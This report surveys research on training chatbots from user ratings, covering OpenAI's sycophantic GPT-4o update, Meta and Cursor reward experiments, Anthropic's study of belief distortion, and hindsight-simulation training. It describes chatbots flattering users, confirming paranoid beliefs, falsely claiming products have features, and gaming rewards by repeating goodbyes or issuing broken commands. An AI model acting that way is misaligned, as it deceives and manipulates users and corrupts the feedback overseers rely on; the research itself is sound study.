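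Adding a training signal that is useful on its own can still do harm, because it reduces the weight of the others. In an invented example, a company's main signal gives an honest reply 8 and a flattering one 7, while users would give them 5 and 9. If users' ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 7.7 to 7.2. At 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.6 to 7.1, and training starts to favour flattery although the main signal hasn't changed.

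OpenAI believes that something like this happened. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and the company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. It wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's teams reached a simpler conclusion, that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

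Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions without involving users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. The group liked the new version and, according to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, was more likely to return each day. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

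The A/B test was a weak check on the training. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the model had been trained partly to get a thumbs-up. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the test too.

The doubts came from experienced OpenAI staff who talk to each new model and judge whether it behaves as the company wants, not whether they enjoy it. Some of them said this one felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI went with what users preferred and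 finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25.

By Sunday, OpenAI knew the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an older version on Monday. The older version was a flawed baseline, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was one of them.

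The episode shows that real users' approval can favour a model that misinforms them. When one user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. Someone who asked in earnest would have been misled about their prospects. It is much less clear whether the update also changed what users wanted. OpenAI wrote that the model had fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which could change people, but its accounts describe only the model's replies and don't measure users before and after the update. Some users may simply have enjoyed a warmer chatbot, and thumbs-up ratings can't be used to distinguish them from the people it misled.

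OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback. The promise to overrule good A/B results matters most here, because it means the decision to launch doesn't depend only on whether users enjoyed being flattered.

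OpenAI had earlier said that it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve people's well-being, says this is hard because companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes, and because such outcomes are difficult to turn into the frequent signals that training needs. Even if a company did train on long-term satisfaction, the chatbot would have had more time to change the people giving the ratings.

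### How companies have used ratings since

Some companies train directly on what users do, and others give users' reactions a smaller part in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a direct attempt at Meta, which may be the closest equivalent of the simulated-user experiment with real people. They trained a reward model to predict which replies from the chatbot Meta AI would get a heart emoji, and used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then gave users one of three versions, which put no weight, a modest weight or a heavy weight on hearts.

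Users gave 9.7% more hearts to the modestly weighted version and 28% more to the heavily weighted one. Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase was from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The heavily weighted version's average helpfulness score fell by 16%. Hearts increased most in conversations such as role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues also found that their heart predictor was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so it would have done little to discourage misinformation.

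The heavily weighted version learned a way to gain hearts that had little to do with the quality of its answers. Users tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. The study didn't check whether the model treated vulnerable users differently, so it isn't evidence for or against the 2% result.

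Meta took a more cautious approach with its chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions developed between January 2024 and September 2025. They tried predicting five user reactions, including hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but used only thumbs-up and whether the user wrote back within ten minutes. These two signals only helped choose training examples. Annotators' preferences remained the main reward, because the researchers found user signals noisy and could control the quality of the annotators' data.

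Using annotators didn't change the goal, though. They ranked replies by how engaging they were, and Meta judged each new version by whether it increased users' engagement in a week-long test. The reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12's replies higher 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, yet one measure of real users' engagement barely moved and another fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. Testing on real users exposed this failure because version 12 had learned to score well with the reward model without engaging users more. Such a test would be much less likely to expose a chatbot that had won users' approval by misleading them.

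Other developers try to reward more than approval. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a well-being chatbot trained on a mixture of user behaviours. The reward includes signs of therapeutic progress, so that the model can't score well just by getting people to come back. The developers checked for reward hacking before release and would have stopped their live test if distress or complaints had risen. They acknowledge that the same method could just as easily maximise engagement.

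Coding assistants may be an easier case, because programmers can often check the work. Cursor, which makes programming software, relies on what its users do rather than on their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release a retrained version of its coding model every five hours, using signals from users' responses to the previous version. In live tests, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

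This model found loopholes too. The developers discarded examples in which it issued a broken command, so it learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Part of its reward also depended on the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky ones by asking the user questions, much as the booking assistant learned to avoid trouble by talking people out of booking. Jackson and colleagues noticed the fall in editing and changed the reward. They argue that real users trying to get something done are hard to fool, which is plausible when the user can run the code, but the people in the booking experiment couldn't see that the booking had failed.

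## How users rate AI conversations that misled them

Users are unlikely to give a chatbot a thumbs-down for misleading them if they don't know that it did. A traveller whose chatbot only pretended to book a flight will find out at the airport, and is likely to rate it badly. But someone whose chatbot has convinced them that their neighbours are spying on them may never realise they were misled, and may even be grateful for the warning.

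The main evidence on how real users rate such conversations concerns Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, and applied the same analysis to 563,612 interactions from the preceding 14 months that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

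### Distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions

Sharma and colleagues looked for three kinds of distortion, which they illustrate with a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort this person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is degraded scrubland, when in fact endangered species live there. It could distort their value judgment by pressing them, without their noticing, to put economic needs above the environment. Or it could distort their action. If they care about the forest but are short of time, they might ask the chatbot to write their public comment, and the comment might not express their position.

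A transcript seldom shows what someone valued before the conversation, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. They compare this potential to that of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient knows about their own health. That control creates a potential for harm even if the doctor behaves perfectly. A chat has potential for distortion when Claude confirms a doubtful belief, or when a user leaves moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude.

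A conversation counts as actual distortion only if it contains some sign that the harm took place. For beliefs, the sign might be that a user writes "you've opened my eyes" and then acts on a false belief. For actions and value judgments, it is often regret, as when a user sends a message that Claude drafted and returns to say "it wasn't me".

One Claude model filtered out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In a check against human graders, over 95% of its grades were within one level of theirs. In its summary of the study, Anthropic puts severe potential at roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. The researchers found signs of actual distortion of beliefs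 in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%, but none for value judgments.

Claude usually gave users what they asked for. When it misled them about what was true, it most often did so by flattering and agreeing with them, and rarely by making things up outright. Some users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". They took each reply as proof and came back with a larger theory.

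### Harm that users notice and harm that changes them

Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of all the rated interactions. Sharma and colleagues compared this baseline with the ratings of conversations that showed moderate or severe potential for distortion, and of those that showed signs of actual distortion:

| What was distorted | Ratings where there was potential | Ratings where there were signs of actual distortion |
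|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgments | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Actions | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

Two people might ask Claude about their partners. One sends a message Claude wrote, gets a hurt reply, and realises they would never have put it that way. They still have their own idea of how to treat a partner, and the advice was bad by that standard. The other comes to believe, wrongly, that their partner is a manipulative narcissist, ends the relationship, and thanks Claude for the warning. This person is judging the conversation by the false belief it gave them, and the advice would have been excellent if that belief were true.

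The first person noticed the harm and can report it in a rating. For the second person, the harm changed the judgment they use to rate the conversation, so a worse outcome can lead to a better score. Asking the second person again later may not help, because some users in the study had built theories in which any new evidence counted as confirmation. Most users with signs of actual belief distortion expressed continued belief and no regret, even though some had lost money or relationships.

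Training a chatbot on these ratings would discourage it from writing messages that users regret sending, because those users gave a thumbs-down. But the effect would be weak, because conversations with only the potential for a distorted action were far more common and scored above the baseline. The ratings would not discourage the chatbot from convincing people of falsehoods they never discover.

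Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers identified actual distortion. They could usually tell that an action or value judgment had gone against a user's values only because the user said so, and a user who writes "you made me do stupid things" is likely to give a thumbs-down. But signs of distorted belief were often expressions of gratitude or conviction, which tend to go with a thumbs-up.

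The method also misses people who regret a message a week later but never come back to say so, and people who have fully adopted Claude's view of what matters, because they have nothing to regret. The low ratings for distorted value judgments therefore come from people who kept enough of their old values to object. They don't show that users can generally tell when a chatbot has changed their values.

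Sharma and colleagues found no actual distortion of value judgments in the December sample, but the ratings of such conversations come from another sample, which covers a longer period and contains only conversations that users chose to rate. People are more likely to rate a conversation that went unusually well or badly, so rare cases turn up more often among the rated ones. In August 2025, about 1% of rated interactions showed signs of actual belief distortion, roughly twenty times the share in December's ordinary traffic, although some of that difference may reflect a change over time. Regretted value judgments could easily appear in the rated sample but not in the December one. They were probably still rare in the rated sample, so their low rating is likely based on few conversations.

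### Limits of the rating data

Users who press the thumbs buttons may differ from the majority who don't, and nobody knows how that majority would have rated their conversations. The researchers also saw each conversation on its own, so they couldn't tell from the transcript if a user later complained in a new chat or fell out with a friend the next day.

More importantly, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. A person who already believes in a plot against them may like being agreed with, so their high rating could reflect a belief they held before the conversation. Sharma and colleagues did check whether the subject of the conversations explained the pattern, since people might rate chats about relationships more warmly than chats about software. They found similar results across subjects.

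Timing could also explain some of the high ratings. Users gave a thumbs-up to 75.7% of rated interactions in October 2024 and 83.7% a year later. Conversations with potential for distortion became more common over the same months, so more of them came from months when ratings were higher. The researchers compared them with the average for the whole period, and they would have scored a little above that average even if their users had rated like everyone else in the same month. This could account for a few percentage points, but it can't explain why users who regretted their actions gave such low ratings.

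### What a preference model rewards

Developers seldom train a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (the reward model in RLHF). They had Claude write 3,600 imaginary conversations in which a poor reply could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, and kept the 360 most likely to draw such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and another Claude model judged which replies supported the distortion.

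The researchers used best-of-N, which takes N replies and keeps the one that a preference model scores highest. A larger N imitates stronger training. If the preference model favoured distorting replies, their share of the selected replies would rise as N increased, and if it penalised them, their share would fall. With a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, the share of distorting replies barely changed.

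This result is better than one might expect from the thumbs data, but it means the preference model offered little protection. If a chatbot already distorts some users' judgment, training it to score well on this model would probably leave the problem about as common as before.

The test also shows how hard it is to say which replies are harmful. In one of the imaginary conversations, a user with a report due at five has eaten nothing by one o'clock and asks the AI to "just decide for me". One reply tells them to stop working and eat, while another gives the same advice but leaves the decision to them. The preference model scored the first at 0.838 and the second at −0.139, and the judging model classified the first as disempowering. Many people would think the first reply gave a hungry, overwhelmed person the clear answer they had asked for. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that users'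 ratings might reflect a real wish to defer, and that their judging model was inconsistent.

### Experiments with flattering chatbots

In an experiment, researchers can give similar people different answers and compare their ratings, which the thumbs data doesn't allow. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

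In the first two experiments, participants imagined being the poster in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had decided that the poster was. Each participant read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat. The researchers had told one version of GPT-4o to treat the participant's behaviour as justified and another to treat it as unjustified.

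After the live chat, people who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one. They were also 10% less willing to apologise, try to put things right or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people rated themselves 62% and 43% more in the right and were 28% and 21% less willing to make amends. Neither a warmer tone nor telling participants that the reply came from a person instead of an AI made a significant difference to either result.

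Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint covers the live chats and one of the experiments with imagined disputes. In both, participants rated the agreeable answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. Some called the agreeable model "objective" or "fair", about as often as others said this of the critical one.

As in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiment, the ratings don't show whether the chatbot had persuaded people or they just liked being agreed with. Either way, a company that trained a model on these ratings would reward flattery, as OpenAI appears to have done with its GPT-4o update.

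It is also unclear how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism, because the comparison model told people they were in the wrong. No one independently judged who was at fault in the live chats, so some participants may have been right, and the critical model may have talked them into an apology they didn't owe. The imagined disputes are stronger evidence that the flattery misled people, if one trusts the Reddit users' judgment.

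### Influence that leaves the ratings unchanged

A chatbot can also change people's decisions without visibly affecting how they rate it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI, and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it tailored its arguments to their values and personal circumstances without changing its recommendation or evidence.

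This tailoring raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and moved rankings towards the one the AI was arguing for. Rahman and colleagues found no detectable change in any of participants' seven ratings of the AI, which included the quality and correctness of its answers, how much they trusted it, and whether they would come back. They separately tested adapting the AI's manner of speaking to each participant's personality, which did not reliably change the rankings.

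The researchers had chosen stocks that an investor could reasonably rank in any order, so the AI didn't necessarily leave anyone worse off. A study of this size could also miss a small change in ratings. But someone who saw only the ratings would have had no reason to suspect that one version of the AI was changing many more decisions than the other.

Participants reported feeling more influenced by the tailored arguments, but apparently didn't hold this against the AI. That is reasonable enough, since good advice influences people too. But participants would have needed to know the purpose of the influence to judge whether to object.

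In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. For some participants, the chat window labelled manipulative passages as they appeared and explained the hidden incentive behind them. These participants' beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of participants who saw no labels. They also found the advice more biased and harder to act on, and thought the chatbot less ethical, reliable and well-intentioned.

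So people can rate a chatbot lower for manipulation when they know about it. In interviews about an early version of the labels, one person said they had felt the chatbot pushing them but hadn't known how. Without the labels, someone in that position might have nothing specific to complain about.

The comparison is less informative about people whom a chatbot has already persuaded. The labels appeared during the conversation and prevented most of the change in belief, so the low ratings came largely from people who still held their original views. A person who learns of the hidden aim only afterwards might also reject the advice, or might decide that the chatbot was right whatever its motives. A chatbot that became manipulative through training on ratings would also be harder to label, because there might be no written instruction that reveals its aim.

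### Three weeks of flattery

Each rating so far covers a single conversation, but many people return to the same chatbot for months. Li, Jiang and Liu argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) that safety checks on individual replies can miss harm that builds up slowly. They imagine a user who keeps asking whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each sympathetic reply might be acceptable, but together they make it harder for the user to consider any other explanation.

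Li and colleagues call this only a possibility. Their evidence about flattery over time is an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. It involved 1,364 American adults, including a control group that didn't use a chatbot. The others were assigned a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot and discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. Many of the problems involved doubtful behaviour, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so agreeing with the user could do some harm.

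People with the flattering chatbot consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than users of the other two chatbots did. They also felt better afterwards, felt more understood, and were more inclined to follow the advice. Their feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions.

Yet users of the flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral chatbot. They didn't spend less time with others or report feeling significantly less understood by them. Users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, but among users of the flattering one, this gap was only 0.13 points. Ibrahim and colleagues' analysis suggests that the narrower gap explains part of the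 drop in satisfaction, perhaps because friends seem less impressive beside a chatbot that always seems to understand.

If so, the chatbot changed the standard by which people judge their friends, and the harm showed up in their opinion of their friends. A survey about the chatbot would have measured only the benefit. Users of the flattering chatbot also became almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family, who might have told them they were wrong.

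The drop in satisfaction was small, about a fifth of a point, and three weeks is too short to show whether it would grow or fade. Users' emotional well-being didn't differ between the three chatbots, and the flattering one didn't make people rate themselves higher relative to the average person. In a separate study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering chatbot didn't make them blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with a neutral one did. This is a reason to suspect that some of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from their critical model, though the two teams measured different things.

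Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people try all three styles, without labels, and choose the chatbot they would most like to keep talking to. Of these people, 54.6% chose the flattering one. They were more likely than the other participants to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

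## Feedback given after simulated outcomes

A company could wait until users know how a chatbot's advice turned out before asking them about it, but that is slow, and any bad advice will already have hurt them. Liang and colleagues instead show raters a simulated outcome, in a method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS).

### From conversation to training

Liang and colleagues work mainly with an imaginary online shop. It offers three televisions, and a shopper needs one with 8K resolution, which gives an extremely detailed picture. The chatbot has a list of each set's features, but the shopper can learn them only by asking. The training data comes from repeating these steps:

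1. The shopper talks to the chatbot.
2. The shopper decides which set to buy, if any.
3. A language model acting as a "world model" works out the result, for example that the new television doesn't have 8K.
4. The shopper, now knowing the result, compares this shop's service with a second shop's and picks the better one.
5. The developers adjust the chatbot to make conversations like the winning one more likely.

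Liang and colleagues compare this method with ordinary RLHF, which is the same except that it omits step 3. Without that step, the shopper gives foresight feedback instead of hindsight feedback, and so has to guess how the purchase will go.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

To show why the extra step matters, Liang and colleagues split a person's evaluator state into two parts. The first, $z$, is what the person believes and feels when the conversation ends. The second, written $w$ here, is the person's preferences. The conversation can change $z$, but they assume $w$ stays fixed.

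If the conversation ends at step $k$, the user's utility over the next $N$ steps is

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t; w)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is what the user does, and $r$ is the reward by the user's preferences. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Write $EU(s, z; w)$ for the utility a user can expect on average if the world is really in state $s$ and they act on the beliefs in $z$. The two values are then

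$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z; w)\big]$$

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_{\text{sim}}}\big[EU(s, z; w)\big]$$

Foresight value and hindsight value are both averages over possible states of the world, such as "option A has 8K" and "option A doesn't", but they use different probabilities. Foresight value uses $b(\cdot \mid z)$, the user's own beliefs after talking to the chatbot, so the chatbot can raise it by making the user too optimistic. Hindsight value uses $P_{\text{sim}}$, the world model's probabilities. Developers can leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt so that nothing the chatbot told the user can affect those probabilities.

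The user's state $z$ still appears in both averages because it determines what the user does next. A chatbot can therefore raise the hindsight value by helping the user choose well, as it is meant to.

Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K. Buying a set without it is worth −1 to the shopper, buying the cheapest set with it would be worth 1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot claims option A is the cheapest set with 8K, and the shopper is 90% sure this is true, the foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

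| What the chatbot tells the shopper | What the shopper does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A has 8K | Buys option A | 0.8 | −1 |
| None of the sets has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Lying earns the chatbot a higher rating than telling the truth under foresight feedback, but a lower one under hindsight feedback. The 90% figure is invented, but Liang and colleagues saw much the same behaviour in their trained chatbots. When no TV had 8K, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them did, while the one trained with RLHS said that none did.

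The world model doesn't have to be perfect for this to work. If it wrongly gave option A a 30% chance of having 8K, the lie would have a hindsight value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is still worse than telling the truth. A more convincing lie would raise the shopper's estimate above 90% without changing the world model's 30% estimate.

### What the theory proves

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far ahead a rater needs to see. They assume that the reward at each step always lies between a minimum $r_{\min}$ and a maximum $r_{\max}$. If someone compares two policies by their first $N$ steps of consequences, the difference in utility they find is off from the full difference by at most

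$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

The possible error shrinks quickly as $N$ grows. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, it is 18 at $N = 0$, about 6 at $N = 10$, and less than 0.1 at $N = 50$.

The step from utilities to ratings assumes that raters are "Boltzmann-rational", meaning they usually choose the better of two options and do so more reliably when the gap in utility is larger. Such a rater might pick the better option 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3. If these raters see far enough ahead, their choices become almost as reliable as if they had seen every consequence.

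The theorem assumes that the rater sees what would really happen, so it doesn't cover errors in the simulation. Liang and colleagues argue separately that an imperfect world model can be trusted because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the user. The theorem also assumes that raters judge the consequences by the preferences the user had all along.

### Tests with simulated shoppers

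The researchers trained two small Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as shop assistants. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the shopper and the world model. Each product had a price and eight features, some of them unspecified, so the chatbot sometimes didn't have the answer either. Each task's training set contained 10,000 comparisons.

The researchers measured true utility separately from satisfaction. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product without the required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid. In one test, two televisions had the required 8K, at $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the cheaper one scored 1 and buying the more expensive one scored 0.77.

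Training on immediate feedback made the shoppers more satisfied but left them worse off. With Llama-2-7B, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. With RLHS, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but true utility was higher, at 0.18. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern when the chatbot recommended restaurants or online courses.

Those figures come from a training method in which the chatbot keeps writing new replies and a reward model scores them. With immediate feedback, a method that learns only from a fixed set of comparisons did less damage, leaving true utility at −0.51. A chatbot's advice seems to have become worse as it had more opportunity to search for replies that pleased shoppers.

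*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the chatbots trained on immediate feedback with questions about products whose features the researchers controlled. When a product lacked the required feature, the share of replies claiming that it had the feature rose from 11.8% before training to 67.9% afterwards. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Its answers to multiple-choice questions, which the researchers used to estimate what it treated as true, remained fairly sound, so it hadn't simply lost track of the facts. But its claims to shoppers no longer followed those answers closely. One would expect this if the ratings rewarded optimism whether or not it was justified.

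### Tests with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the chatbots in the imaginary shop. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K, and chose whether to ask about the feature, ask about the price, or make a decision. Half got replies from a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half from one trained with RLHS. Everyone rated the service out of 5 right after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose to keep the product or return it. The researchers counted returns as regret.

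| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have no reason to prefer the honest chatbot, and might even choose the misleading one. The outcome changed people's ratings of the misleading chatbot by more than a point but barely affected their ratings of the honest one. Immediate ratings of the honest chatbot were also informative, since people who rated it higher had usually done better. The researchers found no significant relationship between immediate ratings of the misleading chatbot and how well people had done.

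This is good evidence that people revise their ratings when an outcome shows that a chatbot misled them. But the study tested an easy case, because participants knew exactly what they were supposed to want and could see clearly from the outcome whether they had got it.

### A buyer who no longer wants 8K

A chatbot that can't honestly sell a shopper an 8K television could also try to talk the shopper out of wanting one. Over a long and friendly conversation, it might say that people who fuss about resolution have forgotten how to enjoy a film. The shopper comes to agree and buys a 4K set. The simulated outcome shows that the set has 4K resolution, as the shopper expected, so the rating stays high. The purchase is worth −1 by the shopper's original preferences but may be worth 1 by the new ones.

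Hindsight simulation corrects false predictions, but this shopper didn't make any. The formulas use the same preferences $w$ in both values, so the theory doesn't cover a chatbot that changes them. A real shopper will judge the outcome by whatever preferences they have by then. In the two-part identity for final reward, RLHS removes the gains from making a person overoptimistic but not those from changing what the person wants.

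The experiments couldn't have exposed this problem because they reminded raters of what they wanted. The prompt asking the simulated shopper for a verdict repeated the "absolute requirement", and people in the human study learned whether their purchase met the requirement the researchers had given them. A developer could do the same by recording what each customer wants at the start and showing it to them again before they give a rating. But a customer who had sensibly changed their mind would then have to explain why the old wish no longer mattered.

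Some changes of mind are sensible. If the chatbot had explained that nobody can see the difference between 4K and 8K from the shopper's sofa, the shopper would also have stopped wanting 8K. In that case, the shopper wanted 8K only for a sharp picture, and dropped the wish because of a factual claim. An outcome could test that claim by letting the shopper compare both screens from the sofa. The shopper is better informed if the claim is true and will find out if it is false. A simulation that reports only the set's resolution can't test the claim. But if the chatbot has changed what the shopper ultimately cares about, no outcome will show that the shopper made a mistake.

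Chatbots can change people's choices when people aren't required to check. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book from a selection in which the researchers had picked one in five titles at random to be "sponsored". When the sponsored titles only had favourable placement in search results, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot promoted them in conversation. Because the sponsorship was random, the promoted books were probably no better on average than the others. A buyer who received the book they ordered would still have little reason to complain.

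### What the outcome leaves out

RLHS raters still read the conversation before they judge the outcome. The simulated shopper's prompt contains the full dialogue with each shop. So even if a chatbot can't affect the outcome that the world model reports, it can affect how the shopper judges that outcome. For example, it might say that advanced televisions often need a few weeks of adjustment, so that a shopper who later learns of constant faults is more forgiving.

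Buyers also learn only about the product they bought. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot trained with RLHS said that only the $950 one was suitable. The racks did adjust, so the outcome gave the shopper no reason to complain, although the purchase scored only 0.81 on the researchers' own measure. Liang and colleagues also tried an "oracle" version in which the rater sees information about every option. The rater would then see the cheaper dishwasher, but in most real decisions nobody can show people how all the alternatives would have gone.

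People who bought nothing received no new information. If a chatbot wrongly tells a shopper that no television has 8K, the shopper leaves without learning of the error and may remain grateful for the chatbot's apparent honesty. The utility measure doesn't capture this harm either, because it gives every non-buyer 0 whether or not the shop had a suitable product. A chatbot that is unsure of its facts could therefore protect its score by discouraging people from buying. The booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained did something similar when it steered users away from bookings that would fail.

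### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues tested a weaker world model by using the 7-billion-parameter chatbot's underlying model instead of the 70-billion one. True utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback. This supports their argument that a somewhat inaccurate simulator can still be useful.

But the argument covers only errors that the chatbot might try to create. The chatbot can still exploit errors already in the world model, because it influences what the shopper buys and so which outcome is simulated. Suppose the world model gives option A a 60% chance of having 8K when it doesn't have it. Buying option A then has a hindsight value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, compared with 0 for buying nothing. The chatbot again has a reason to lie, this time to steer shoppers towards a product that the world model overrates.

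The simulated shopper can also be wrong. To check this, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the simulated shopper's preferred shop every time. Ten is a small sample, though, and a simulator that matched the majority only three-quarters of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten. The scenarios also had fairly clear answers. Studies of less clear-cut tasks have found larger differences between simulated and real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators were too cooperative and gave uniformly more positive feedback than people did. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users underestimated how often an agent would succeed with real people on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on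 moderately difficult ones.

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, could compare simulated customers with records of real purchases. A Chinese matchmaking service had used an AI sales agent in 2,790 conversations, 793 of which ended in a verified payment. Chen gave a simulator the first part of each conversation and had it write the customer's next message. Another model then placed the real and simulated messages on a five-stage scale, from resisting to deciding to buy.

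The simulator was only 0.09 of a stage too keen when playing customers who eventually paid, but 0.40 of a stage too keen when playing those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, while their simulated versions resisted in 13.5% and spent much more time considering the offer. Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient made it less keen overall, but too reluctant when playing buyers, so the difference between the two groups hardly changed.

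Chen thinks that earlier checks missed this because they compared simulators with paid participants who had been given a goal. A person whose task is to book a flight never really decides against going. Liang and colleagues' shoppers had a similar task. They could decline to buy but couldn't lose interest in having 8K, so they are a poor test of how well a simulator would imitate a customer whose wishes are changing. After a sales pitch, 75% of Chen's simulated customers were considering the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. Training a sales chatbot on such overly keen customers could make pressure look more effective than it is.

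### Learning from users' next messages

Developers can avoid simulating people by using what real users write after an answer. A user might run the chatbot's code and report an error, or complain that an answer was too long. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that 26.51% of user messages in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, are follow-ups of this kind. In its method, the model uses the follow-up to rewrite its answer and is then trained to prefer the rewrite to the original.

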